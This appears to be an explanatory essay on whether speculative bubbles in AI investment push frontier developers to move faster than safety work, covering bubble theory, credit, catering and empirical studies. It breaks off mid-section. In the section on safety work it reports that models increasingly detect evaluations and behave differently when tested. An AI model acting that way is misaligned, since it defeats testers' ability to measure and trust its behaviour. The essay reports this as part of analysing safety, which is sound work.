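# Speculative Bubbles in AI Investment and Their Effect on Safety Work

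## Capital, prices and the AI boom

In a speculative bubble, an asset sells for more than its future earnings justify because buyers expect to resell it at a higher price. In the 2020s, investors have put very large sums into the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models, the data centers that run the models, and the makers of the chips in those centers. Economists disagree about whether this boom is a bubble. The answer matters most directly to shareholders and lenders. It also matters to AI safety, because the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, pay for much of their computing power and staff with money from investors or a parent company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known frontier developers.

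In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Shareholders would collect the profits if the technology succeeds, but everyone would bear the harm of a catastrophe. Whether a developer's share price can push it to move too fast depends on what role share prices play in a company's decisions.

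### How prices steer capital

In a market economy, prices guide how much steel, skilled labor and saving go into data centers and how much into houses or power stations, without anyone deciding the totals. Hayek (1945) illustrated this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* with the example of tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a source of it fails, the price rises. Users then economize on tin and turn to substitutes, which raises demand for those substitutes. Hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarce, and Hayek thought this economy of knowledge was the most significant fact about the price system. But people who respond to a price without knowing its cause will respond in the same way when the cause is a mistake.

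Capital has prices too. The cost of capital is the return that investors demand for funding a project, and a project is worth doing only if it earns more than that. Three kinds of price set it for AI companies (the numbers that follow are only illustrations):

- Share prices. If the stock market values a company's equipment at $150 for every $100 that the equipment cost, the company can sell new shares, install more equipment and leave its existing owners better off. Economists call the ratio of market value to cost Tobin's q.
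- Bond yields. A bond pays fixed sums, so its yield falls when its price rises, and new borrowers can then borrow more cheaply. A data center that returns 7% a year makes sense for a company that borrows at 5% and none for a company that borrows at 8%.
- Venture valuations. A private company and its investors agree on a value for the company at each funding round. A developer that raises $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion gives up a tenth of itself. At $50 billion it gives up a fiftieth.

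There is evidence that capital follows opportunity where financial markets are well developed. Wurgler (2000), in *Financial markets and the allocation of capital*, compared up to 28 manufacturing industries in each of 65 countries between 1963 and 1995, and measured how strongly investment in an industry rose when its output grew. The response was several times stronger in Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States than in countries with small financial markets, such as Bangladesh and Panama. These are correlations between countries, which also differ in state ownership and legal protection for investors, and Wurgler found that both matter.

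Using later American data, Lee, Shin and Stulz (2016) found in *Why does capital no longer flow more to the industries* that until the mid-1990s, the industries that raised the most outside money had a higher q than those that raised the least. After 1996 the order reversed. Many highly valued companies were investing less and using the surplus to buy back their own shares. With those companies excluded, the old pattern held throughout. A high share price makes expansion cheaper, but managers can choose not to expand. In the AI boom they have mostly chosen to do so. The largest technology companies paid for most of their building out of their own cash flow through 2024, but their capital spending is now on course to exceed that cash flow, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, a Chicago Booth article by the finance writer and teacher Stefan Hepp.

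### Fundamental value and false signals

To call a price wrong, one needs a standard. Economists use fundamental value: what an asset is worth from the cash it will pay out, discounted for time and risk. If an asset pays d₁ next year, d₂ the year after and so on, and investors require a return of r, then

fundamental value = d₁/(1 + r) + d₂/(1 + r)² + d₃/(1 + r)³ + …

An asset that pays $10 a year forever is worth $10/r, where r is the required return. At 5% it is worth $200, and at 4% it is worth $250, even though the payments are the same. Cheap credit can therefore raise valuations without any change in expected earnings from AI.

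*Bubbles* (Brunnermeier, 2008) defines a bubble as a price held above fundamental value because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Models differ on whether the buyers must be irrational, and bubbles funded by borrowing do more damage than others. The definition does not require a crash. *Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites a study of 40 steep price booms in American industries since 1928. Prices fell by at least 40% within two years in 21 of them and kept rising in the other 19. A rapid price rise is therefore weak evidence of a bubble, and fundamental value is itself hard to estimate because it depends on earnings decades away.

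A technology can succeed even if the investment in it was a bubble. According to Chicago Booth, the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s became indispensable, but many of the financial structures behind their first owners collapsed.

When a price is above fundamental value, it gives companies a false signal to produce more of the overpriced asset. *Why Bubbles Occur* argues that they may even produce assets that cost more to make than they are worth to society. The steel and engineers used to make them are then unavailable to other projects.

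### Too much investment, or the wrong investment

Overinvestment means building too much, while malinvestment means building the wrong things because of misleading prices or interest rates. Data centers can be examples of both.

Overinvestment occurs when companies build more than customers want. For example, companies might build ten data centers and enough power plants to run them all, when customers want the output of only six. Building less would have avoided the four idle data centers. Malinvestment occurs when companies build the wrong mix. Customers might want the output of all ten data centers, but four stand idle for lack of power because high valuations drew money, turbines and electricians into data centers when power plants were needed. The same total spending, divided differently, would have served everyone.

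The distinction comes from the Austrian school economist Ludwig von Mises. In a chapter of *Human Action*, excerpted by Mises Daily as *Malinvestment, Not Overinvestment, Causes Booms*, he compares businesses in a credit boom to a master builder who overestimates his supply of materials. The builder lays foundations too large for the bricks he has and discovers the shortage halfway up. His mistake is how he used his materials, though observers who see the oversized foundations complain of too much building. Mises also held that a credit boom cannot produce overinvestment across a whole economy, because new credit does not create new materials. The essence of the boom is "investment in wrong lines", a phrase Khan quotes on the Mises Institute's blog.

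One can use the distinction without accepting that stronger claim. Companies can overbuild a single industry, and *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) raises the possibility that AI companies will add capacity defensively and duplicate one another's. But a data center without electricity is a malinvestment only if a false price helped to put it there. If it lacks electricity because slow permits delayed the power plant, the permits are the cause.

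### Who funds whom

The savings behind the boom belong mostly to pension funds, insurers, endowments and individuals. This money reaches AI through shares, bonds, venture funds and private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks). Several kinds of company then pass it along.

| Who | Where the money comes from | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Venture investors, cloud companies, customers, public share sales | Computing power, staff |
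| Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle) | Profits from older businesses, bonds | Data centers, chips, leases, stakes in developers |
| Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips | Loans secured on the chips, private credit | More chips |
| Data-center owners and special-purpose vehicles | Project loans, private credit, insurers, pension funds | Buildings and equipment to lease to the companies above |
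| Chip makers, builders and suppliers of power equipment | Sales to all of the above | Production and, for some chip makers, stakes in customers or guarantees of their debts |

A special-purpose vehicle is a separate company created to own one project and carry its debt. Chicago Booth describes one that the asset managers Apollo and Blackstone created in June 2026 to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The vehicle buys chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments service the debt, which stays off Anthropic's books. If the payments stop, the vehicle sells the chips. If they sell for too little, their manufacturer, Broadcom, has promised to make up the difference. The safest lenders in the deal therefore rely on Broadcom, whose own credit depends on building AI chips, so an AI slump that triggered the promise would also make Broadcom less able to keep it.

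Suppliers also finance their own customers. Capacity's *What is circular financing in AI infrastructure* (2026) defines circular financing as a deal in which a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI developer or neocloud, or lends to it, and the recipient commits to years of purchases from its backer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how this works when a cloud company invests in a developer. The developer spends the money on computing power, mostly from the same cloud company. The larger training budget then helps to justify a higher valuation at the next funding round, so the cloud company gains both revenue and a more valuable stake.

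These sales are real, since the chips exist and people use them. But a sale normally shows that the customer valued the product enough to spend its own money on it, so a sale funded by the seller is weaker evidence of demand. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) describes advantages of such ties, along with the danger that one company's failure would cause the next to fail.

Borrowing on this scale is recent. Using data up to mid-2018, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning to Love the AI Bubble* argued that an AI bubble would do little harm because shareholders, not banks, were financing it. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that AI's demand for capital may be pushing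 up real interest rates around the world.

Higher interest rates lead homebuilders and power companies to economize on capital, just as a higher price leads users of tin to economize in Hayek's example. They should do so if AI really is the best use of the capital, but if AI valuations are inflated, they are giving up sound projects to make room for unsound ones.

### What safety work is

Safety work consists of testing, alignment research (the attempt to make models reliably pursue the aims their developers intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. It also includes the time a developer allows for these before training a model further or releasing it. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes the main technical and organizational methods (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Evaluations measure whether a model has a dangerous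 ability, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for ways around the model's restrictions. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer can release a model in stages, starting with a few users. After release, it can monitor the model continuously and control who has access.

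Most safety work draws on the same resources as product work. Evaluations and alignment experiments run on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Researchers who can find a flaw in a frontier model can often improve the model too. A month of testing before release delays the new model's revenue by a month, while rivals may be selling theirs. Some safety work still pays for itself, because companies want secure and reliable software. The commercial case is weakest for work that guards against harms that would fall mainly on outsiders.

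It is also hard for outsiders to tell when a developer is skimping on safety work. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often detect that they are being tested and behave differently. They add that a red team's failure to find problems does not show that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little access or few resources. Most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, so the amount of safety work depends heavily on what each developer chooses to spend, and pressure from investors could influence that choice.

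### Two questions and a causal chain

Do inflated valuations lead companies to develop or release models faster than safety work can keep up? And do they misdirect money meant for safety, either toward the wrong kinds of work or away from safety altogether?

For the first answer to be yes, four things must hold in sequence.

1. Credit and belief raise prices. Cheap loans, or confidence that someone will pay more later, lift AI valuations above fundamental value. If AI will earn enough to justify the valuations, there is no bubble to blame.
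2. High prices raise investment. Developers and their suppliers use cheap capital to build more than they otherwise would. They could instead hold the cash, or buy back shares as American companies did after 1996.
3. Investment raises speed. The money turns into chips and staff, and better models arrive sooner. Where electricity or chip production is the real limit, extra money may only bid up the price of both.
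4. Speed outruns safety. Safety work fails to grow as fast as the models' abilities. This step could even run in reverse, since a company with ample funds can afford more testing and a later release.

The second question is how investment affects safety work. A boom can increase developers' safety budgets and the wealth of donors who hold AI shares. But it can also raise the price of the researchers and chips that safety work needs, and shift spending toward safety work that helps sell products.

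If each of the four steps in this chain independently had a 70% chance of holding, the whole chain would hold only about 24% of the time. But a broken step would not show that developers are moving at a safe pace. Fundamental value counts the cash that reaches an asset's owners and leaves out the hazard externality, the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on other people. A correctly priced AI company could therefore still move too fast. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a sign that it will not slow its frontier work substantially unless the rest of the industry does too, a position a company could take with or without a bubble. The case that a bubble harms safety therefore requires evidence that developers move faster, or take less care, than they would if investors valued them correctly.

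## How a price comes apart from fundamentals

Fundamental value counts every payment that an asset will ever make, but few buyers plan to hold a share forever. A buyer who means to sell in a year cares about next year's dividend and next year's price. If p₀ is today's price, r the required return and E[…] the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, then

p₀ = (E[d₁] + E[p₁])/(1 + r)

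Whoever buys next year will think about the following year in the same way, so p₁ depends on d₂ and p₂, and p₂ depends on d₃ and p₃. Substituting each price into the one before it gives, after n years,

p₀ = E[d₁]/(1 + r) + E[d₂]/(1 + r)² + … + E[dₙ]/(1 + r)ⁿ + E[pₙ]/(1 + r)ⁿ

As n grows, the dividend terms add up to fundamental value. Economists usually assume that the last term, the discounted resale price, shrinks to zero. If it does not, the price contains a bubble.

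### Rational bubbles

A price can include a bubble and still satisfy the formula every year, provided investors expect the bubble to grow at the required return. Brunnermeier gives this condition in a set of lecture slides as b₀ = E[b₁]/(1 + r), where b₀ is the bubble today, b₁ is the bubble next year, and r is the required return. At 8%, a share with a fundamental value of $100 can sell for $130 as long as buyers expect the extra $30 to become $32.40 next year. These buyers aren't making a mistake, since each expects to earn the normal 8%.

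Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson added the possibility of collapse in 1982. If a bubble survives each year with probability π and otherwise vanishes, investors earn their required return r on average only if a surviving bubble grows by a factor of (1 + r)/π. With an 8% required return and a 10% yearly chance of collapse, the bubble must grow by 20% a year (1.08/0.9 = 1.2). It has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years, by which time it is about six times its original size. A bubble that looks more fragile has to grow faster, by 35% a year if the chance of collapse is 20%. Statistical tests for bubbles look for this kind of explosive growth. *Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, also allows the chance of collapse to depend on the bubble's age, its size or economic news. Investors can be certain that the bubble will burst and still hold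 it, because they do not know when it will happen.

Rational bubbles need an unending supply of future buyers. If everyone knew that an asset would stop trading in 2040, the last buyer would pay only for the remaining dividends. The previous buyer would foresee this and also pay no more than the dividends were worth, as would every buyer before that. A rational bubble therefore cannot form on a ten-year bond or on AI chips with a known working life, though it could form on land or on a company's shares. Allen and Gale (2000) object in *Bubbles and Crises* that rational bubbles arise only under rather special conditions, and that the theory does not explain what starts or ends them.

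### Disagreement and the right to resell

Other theories start from disagreement among investors. Levin's lecture notes, *Bubbles and Crashes* (2006), describe a theorem that rational traders who start with the same beliefs cannot sustain a speculative bubble, even if they later learn different things, because an offer to sell would warn the buyer that the seller knew something bad. In these theories, a bubble therefore requires investors to disagree about what the same evidence means.

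Edward Miller pointed out in 1977 that disagreement raises prices when pessimists cannot sell short. A short seller borrows a share, sells it and hopes to buy it back for less. This is risky because the owner may demand the share back early and there is no limit to how far the price can rise. Pessimists who cannot sell short can only stay away, so the optimists set the price. Suppose investors' valuations of a share range evenly from $50 to $150, and the most optimistic fifth have enough money to buy every share. The price will be $130, although the average valuation is $100. Private companies are almost impossible to sell short, so the same effect can inflate their valuations in venture funding rounds.

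Michael Harrison and David Kreps showed in 1978 that a price can exceed even the most optimistic investor's estimate of fundamental value. Suppose everyone will learn next year whether AI models have become much cheaper to run, and all investors put the chance at 50%. One group thinks cheaper models would attract far more use, so a chip maker's share would be worth $120 if costs fall and $80 if they do not. The other group thinks cheaper models would need fewer chips, and reverses the two figures. Each group would value the share at $100 today if it could not resell it. But whatever the news, one group will be willing to pay $120 next year. If both groups have plenty of money and nobody can sell short, the share sells for $120 today (ignoring interest), of which $20 is the value of the right to resell.

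In 2003, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong traced the disagreement to overconfidence. In their model, each group of investors trusts its own source of information too much, so the groups take turns being the more optimistic one, and shares change hands each time they switch. The more their opinions fluctuate, the more the right to resell is worth. They therefore predicted heavy trading and volatile prices during a bubble.

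### Why informed traders ride a bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why professional investors might leave a share overpriced, even if together they had enough money to bring its price back to fundamental value by selling. In the paper's model, enthusiastic amateurs drive the price up unusually fast, and fundamentals justify the rise only until some unknown date. After that date, professionals discover the overpricing one after another, without knowing how many others discovered it before them.

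The bubble bursts once a certain fraction of professional investors have sold, and only that fraction can sell at the high price. An investor who sells alone has no effect on the bubble and misses any further gains. Holding on is worthwhile as long as the chance of a crash, multiplied by the loss it would cause, is smaller than the extra return. For example, if a share gains 2% a month more than a safe investment and would lose 40% in a crash, holding it for another month is worthwhile if the chance of a crash that month is below 5%.

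The price can stay too high long after every professional investor knows it is. Public news can end the bubble even if it contains little information about fundamentals, because it prompts many professionals to sell at the same time.

Two hedge funds illustrate the dilemma. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued in the late 1990s but kept holding them. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned after heavy losses in April 2000. The Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares and closed because its returns fell behind those of funds that did. Both cases fit the model, but Abreu and Brunnermeier chose them to illustrate it, not to test it. The model also assumes the amateurs' optimism, so it better explains why a bubble lasts than why it starts.

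### Buying with borrowed money

Credit can raise a price above fundamental value even if nobody hopes to resell. Borrowers may overpay because lenders will bear part of any loss, a mechanism economists call risk shifting. Doblas-Madrid and Lansing distinguish this from speculative bubbles, in which buyers pay extra for the chance to sell to a "greater fool". Allen and Gale call both cases bubbles because they use the term for any price above fundamental value.

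Suppose an asset will pay 150 or 50 with equal odds, so it is worth 100 on average. A buyer pays 120 for it, using 10 of their own money and an interest-free loan of 110. The loan is non-recourse, so if the buyer defaults, the lender can take the asset but nothing else the buyer owns.

| | Gain if the asset pays 150 | Gain if the asset pays 50 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | +30 | −10 | +10 |
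| Lender | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| Seller, paid 120 for an asset worth 100 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

The buyer has overpaid by 20 and still expects to gain 10, because the lender bears most of the loss when the asset does badly. If the buyer put in the same 10 of their own money and borrowed more on the same terms, they could pay up to 140 before the expected gain disappeared. Competition between such buyers would push the price toward 140.

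All of this depends on the lender underpricing the risk. A lender who understood the asset would refuse to lend 110 against it at any interest rate, since the whole asset pays only 100 on average. At a price of 100, the buyer would need to borrow 90, and the lender would break even by asking for a repayment of 130, or about 44% interest. The buyer would then end up with 20 or nothing, which averages the 10 they put in, so they would gain nothing on average from borrowing.

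Allen and Gale offer one reason lenders might underprice risk. In their model, banks cannot see how borrowers use the money, so they charge everyone the same rate. The banks also cannot invest directly, because they cannot tell good assets from worthless ones. Borrowers bid for a risky asset in fixed supply, and Allen and Gale prove that its price exceeds its fundamental value whenever default is possible. Widening the spread of possible payoffs while keeping their average the same either leaves the price unchanged or enlarges the bubble, because borrowers keep the additional gains and pass the additional losses to the banks. The bubble can form without government guarantees, though they can make it worse.

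This explanation fits loans to special-purpose vehicles less well, because the lenders know exactly which chips or buildings they are paying for and the borrowers have less scope to hide risk. The lenders could still misjudge what the chips will be worth in five years, which would have much the same effect on prices.

Allen and Gale also studied borrowers who must sell the asset to repay their loans, much like those the economist Hyman Minsky called Ponzi finance. The price they can sell at depends on how much credit the next buyers can get. In a numerical example, future credit is equally likely to be at any level from zero to twice today's. The results depend heavily on the cost of investing, which limits how much each buyer takes on. When it is high, the price is 0.31 against a fundamental value of 0.25, and borrowers default only if credit shrinks by more than 10%. When it is very low,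 buyers compete harder and the price is 0.47 against a fundamental value of 0.29. Borrowers then default unless credit grows by at least 74%, so the chance of a crisis is 87%. A boom that depends on borrowing can thus end in default even while credit is growing, if it grows less than borrowers were counting on.

Using a later model of risk shifting, *Asset Price Booms and Macroeconomic Policy* (Allen, Barlevy and Gale, 2022) found that limiting how much buyers can borrow may raise asset prices and lead to more speculation with borrowed money, even though such limits seem the obvious remedy. Policies in the model worked better if they discouraged the riskiest investments most.

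### Bubbles with and without credit

Historical evidence supports the idea that credit makes bubbles more harmful. In *Leveraged bubbles*, Jordà, Schularick and Taylor (2015) studied share prices, house prices and bank lending in 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2013. They counted a bubble when inflation-adjusted prices rose unusually far above the country's trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years. They compared the recessions that followed, controlling for growth, investment, inflation, interest rates and the balance of payments.

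In recessions without a preceding bubble, income per person was about 7% above its starting level after five years. The table shows the difference a bubble made, in percentage points, depending on whether lending had grown slower or faster than average.

| Preceding bubble | 1870–2013 | After the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, slow credit growth | −2.4 (not significant) | −0.8 (not significant) |
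| Shares, fast credit growth | −3.7 | −1.5 (not significant) |
| Housing, slow credit growth | −4.0 | −4.3 |
| Housing, fast credit growth | −8.5 | −7.5 |

Losses were larger after both share and housing bubbles when credit grew quickly. But the effect of postwar share bubbles is too small to distinguish from chance, even with fast credit growth. A financial crisis accompanied 7 of the 37 postwar recessions that followed a bubble in shares alone, compared with 11 of the 18 that followed bubbles in both shares and housing.

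Judging by these averages alone, a fall in AI shares would probably do limited damage to the wider economy. But Jordà and colleagues measured lending by banks and similar institutions to businesses and households. Much of the borrowing for AI is through bonds and private credit, which their measure would largely miss. They also count a boom as a bubble only if prices later fall, so their main results concern the damage after a bubble bursts, not the chance that a boom will turn out to be one. The results changed little when they repeated the analysis without requiring a fall.

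### Can anyone identify a bubble?

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that bubbles exist in any useful sense. In his Nobel lecture, he defined a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". He argues that nobody has found a systematic way to predict the decline. Identifying a bubble only after the crash, as anyone can with the dot-com bubble, doesn't help investors or regulators.

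Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested Fama's claim in *Bubbles for Fama*. Of the 40 American price booms they studied, 21 ended in a crash, meaning a fall of at least 40% within two years. They defined a boom as an industry's shares at least doubling within two years and beating the overall market by at least 100 percentage points.

Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a boom, the industries' shares returned about 0%, the same as the overall market. But the chance of a crash was higher after larger rises. It was 14% for an ordinary industry over any two-year period, 20% after a rise of at least 50%, 53% after a rise of at least 100% and 80% after a rise of at least 150%. This risk did not show up in average returns because the industries that escaped a crash returned 46% on average over two years.

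Even investors who correctly predicted a crash would have found it hard to profit. In the 21 booms that crashed, prices first rose another 30% on average, peaking about six months after they met the test. A short seller would have had to bear losses during that rise, which helps explain why professionals might prefer to hold a bubble asset while its price rises.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that booms were more likely to crash if volatility had increased, many companies had issued new shares, newer companies had risen more than older ones, or the price rise had accelerated. Heavy trading did not help distinguish the booms that crashed from those that did not, which weakens the case for using the trading volume predicted by Scheinkman and Xiong as a warning sign.

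Forty booms are a small sample, and some of them overlap. Four were part of the dot-com boom, and the 80% figure is based on only 15 cases. Richardson (2018), in *Discussion of "Bubbles for Fama"*, asked whether the booms were really bubbles and the falls really crashes, and commented on the sample size. Greenwood and colleagues adjusted their statistics for booms in the same year, then studied 107 booms in 31 countries outside the United States. Half of those crashed too, although many belonged to the same worldwide booms. Their evidence counters Fama's complaint that nothing about a crash is predictable. As they acknowledge, it does not prove that the prices were irrational, because investors may reasonably raise their valuations on good news until bad news arrives.

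### New technologies

In papers published in 2006 and 2009, Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argued that shares in a new technology can rise sharply and then crash without anyone having made a mistake, partly because uncertainty about growth raises fundamental value.

If a company will pay $1 next year and its payments will then grow at a steady rate g forever, it is worth $1/(r − g), where r is the return investors require. If r is 10% and investors know that growth will be 5%, the company is worth $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the company is worth $12.50 in one case and $50 in the other, an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but uncertainty has raised the value by more than half. If investors later learn that growth will be only 2%, the price falls by 60%. Someone who studied only the companies that disappointed would mistake every such fall for the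 end of a bubble, even though the earlier price matched the company's expected value.

Their 2009 paper gives another reason why prices can fall even if the technology succeeds. While a technology is small, investors can offset its risks by holding other shares. Once it seems likely to spread through the whole economy, its risks affect almost everything investors own, so they demand a higher return, which lowers share prices.

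Pástor and Veronesi's argument is hard to test because nobody can directly observe how uncertain investors are, and enough uncertainty could justify almost any price. The warning signs that Greenwood and colleagues found are also hard to reconcile with correct prices. Booms with rising volatility tended to be followed by lower returns, whereas investors who priced risk correctly would normally demand higher returns from riskier shares. Still, Pástor and Veronesi's argument means that a crash isn't reliable evidence that the earlier price was wrong.

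*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000 and found bubbles in the shares of the companies behind 37 of them (73%). The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, highly publicized or likely to become more useful as complementary products appeared. But the study defined a bubble as a rapid rise in price followed by a fall, and Pástor and Veronesi would expect the same pattern from a promising technology even if its shares were correctly priced.

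Investors who held shares in the companies behind the innovations through the whole bubble still earned more than a normal return. Sorescu and colleagues take this as a sign that the innovations created real value in spite of the bubbles. The companies usually sold new shares while prices were high, and they raised more money when the bubble was larger.

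## How a wrong price becomes a wrong investment

When a company sells new shares at an inflated price, wealth moves from the new shareholders to the old ones. This is wasteful only if the company spends the proceeds on something worth less than it costs. An inflated price can lead managers to do this because it makes money cheaper, lets them raise more of it, rewards them for pleasing shareholders who will soon sell, or misleads them about demand.

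### Selling overpriced shares

A company that is really worth $100 billion might trade at $200 billion. If it sells $10 billion of new shares and spends the money on a data center worth only $8 billion, the whole company is then worth $108 billion. The new shareholders own 10/210 of it, or about 4.8%, so the original shareholders' part is worth $102.9 billion. The original shareholders have gained $2.9 billion, even though the data center is worth $2 billion less than it cost.

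| $ billions | Build the data center | Keep the cash |
|---|---|---|
| True value of the company | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| Value of the original shareholders' part | 102.9 | 104.8 |
| Original shareholders' gain | +2.9 | +4.8 |
| New shareholders' gain | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| Total gain | −2.0 | 0 |

The original shareholders profit only because the new ones overpaid, and they would have profited more if the company had put the money in the bank. Overpricing is therefore a good reason for the company to sell shares, but not in itself a reason to build anything with the money.

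Stein (1996) proved a general version of this in *Rational Capital Budgeting in an Irrational World*. In his model, managers know what their company is worth and investors overestimate it. Managers who care about long-run value, and who can hold cash or repay debt at no cost, should sell shares when the price is too high but judge each project as they would if the price were right. They may not do this if they want a high share price soon or if leaving the money unspent is costly.

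### Managers who want a high price now

If investors double the value of everything the company owns except its cash, they will value the $8 billion data center at $16 billion. The company will trade at $216 billion if it builds and $210 billion if it does not. Managers who want the highest price this year will build, even if they know the data center will lose money. They may be acting sensibly and honestly for shareholders who have to sell soon.

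Stein described the effect using the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which managers will approve a project. Say investors expect a share to return 10% over the next year, but they have overestimated the company's cash flow by 5%. They will earn 1.10/1.05 − 1, or about 4.8%. Managers with a short horizon should use 4.8% as their hurdle rate, while managers with a long horizon should ignore the investors' mistake and use a rate that reflects the project's real risk, here about 10%.

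Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, call this behavior catering. In their model, a company keeps investing until its last dollar buys only

1/(1 + αq/(q + p))

dollars of true value. Here α is the overpricing as a fraction of true value, q is the rate at which shareholders sell, and p is the rate at which the overpricing fades. The fraction q/(q + p) is how much of the overpricing remains, on average, when shareholders sell. In the example α is 1, so the data center breaks even for shareholders if a quarter of the overpricing is still there when they sell. If the company were only 20% overpriced, building the data center would not pay even for shareholders who sold immediately.

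Polk and Sapienza tested the idea using 31,659 yearly observations of companies between 1963 and 2000. As a proxy for overpricing, they measured how far a company's reported profit exceeded its cash flow, beyond what was usual for that company. Earlier research had found that shares in companies with a large excess tended to do badly afterward, which suggests that investors had overvalued them. After adjusting for Tobin's q and cash flow, an increase of one standard deviation in this measure went with extra investment of about 2% of the company's capital, or 7% of average investment.

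The effect was only slightly smaller among companies that sold no shares that year, so cheap funding from share sales cannot fully explain it. It was about twice as strong in companies that spent heavily on research, whose value is harder to judge, and about 50% stronger in companies whose shares changed hands often. Shares in companies that invested unusually heavily also earned lower returns afterward, which is consistent with poor investments and overpriced shares.

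Frontier developers spend heavily on research, so investors may take a long time to discover that they have misvalued one. But venture investors usually cannot sell quickly, which gives a private developer less reason to cater to them. The incentive to do so grows as a public share sale approaches.

Gilchrist, Himmelberg and Huberman (2005), in *Do stock price bubbles influence corporate investment?*, objected to using Tobin's q in tests like Polk and Sapienza's. Tobin's q is supposed to measure a company's real opportunities, but a bubble raises it too. In their model, this error would tend to hide the effect of overpricing, so it does not explain why Polk and Sapienza found an effect, though it does make the size of that effect less trustworthy.

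### Cheaper money and looser limits

Managers with long horizons may still spend the proceeds of a share sale if holding cash is costly. Some debt is useful to a company, for instance because interest payments reduce its taxes, and a company that sells shares and banks the money may end up with too little. Buying equipment that it can borrow against lets it bring its debt back up. In Stein's model, the hurdle rate then falls part of the way toward the short-horizon rate. If lenders would fund half of the project, the hurdle rate is the average of 10% and 4.8%, or 7.4%.

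Investors may also object to idle cash. In a model of mergers by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, overvalued companies that sell shares cannot simply put the proceeds into government debt. They have to justify the sale by doing something concrete, such as buying another company. AI developers are in a similar position because they often raise money by promising to spend it on computing power. It therefore matters whether a company such as Anthropic spends what it raises or lets cash pile up.

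Gilchrist and colleagues calculated how much a bubble lowers the cost of investment when the bubble comes from disagreement among investors and limits on short selling. A company is the only seller of its new shares, and each sale lowers the price. Like a monopolist, it stops selling before the price falls to fundamental value, so the bubble survives. Investors disagree about the company's business but not about its cash, so the company can profit from the disagreement only by investing in the business.

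In their example, equipment must normally earn 20% a year to cover a 10% return for investors and 10% depreciation. If the company's shares are 40% overpriced and it sells 14% of itself, the equipment needs to earn only 14.2%. If it sells 7% of itself, the figure is 17.0%. The general formula is

required earnings = (1 + r)/(1 + n(B − 1)) − (1 − d)

where r is the return investors require, d is depreciation, n is the fraction of the company sold, and B is the price divided by fundamental value. With 14% sold, managers would accept investments worth only about 95 cents for each dollar spent. That is a much smaller waste than the $8 billion data center, because these managers care about long-run value.

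A large bubble may therefore do little harm if companies sell few shares. Gilchrist and colleagues point out that Amazon and Yahoo sold the public a surprisingly small fraction of their stock in the late 1990s, despite very high valuations.

They then measured disagreement by the spread of analysts' profit forecasts, using 18,421 yearly observations of individual companies. When disagreement about a company increased, its Tobin's q, share sales and investment all tended to rise. But changes in disagreement explained only 1.4% of the variation in companies' investment and 5.9% of the variation in their share sales. These figures leave out anything that raised investment at all companies at once, such as a general boom. Robert Chirinko and Huntley Schaller estimated that the Japanese share bubble of 1987–1989 raised business investment across the economy by about 6–9%, although the result depends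 on several assumptions about how companies invest.

Share prices should affect investment most at companies that need to sell shares to grow. Baker, Stein and Wurgler (2003), in *When Does the Market Matter?*, tested this with 52,101 yearly observations of companies from 1980 to 1999. They ranked companies by how much they probably depended on selling shares, judging by their cash, cash flow, dividends and debt. When Tobin's q was one point higher, the least dependent fifth invested an extra 1.2% of their assets the following year, while the most dependent fifth invested an extra 3.3%. On average, companies invested about 8% of their assets a year.

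Tobin's q may be high because a company has good opportunities, so this pattern alone does not show that companies respond to mispricing. Baker and colleagues therefore also looked at share returns over the following three years. High investment was more strongly associated with low later returns among companies that depended on selling shares, as one would expect if they had invested more because their shares were overpriced.

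The result is still not evidence that high prices cause waste. In the model behind the study, overpriced companies invest the right amount and save the rest of the money they raise. Low prices do the harm, because companies without cash skip good projects rather than sell shares too cheaply. A boom could therefore let young companies fund projects that were already worthwhile. Neoclouds and frontier developers resemble the study's share-dependent companies more than hyperscalers do, since hyperscalers can draw on profits from older businesses.

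### Mistaking a high price for good news

Most share trading takes place between investors and brings the company no money. *The Real Effects of Financial Markets* (Bond, Edmans and Goldstein, 2012) explains why this trading can still affect investment. Managers learn from share prices, their pay often depends on those prices, and they may irrationally use them as an anchor.

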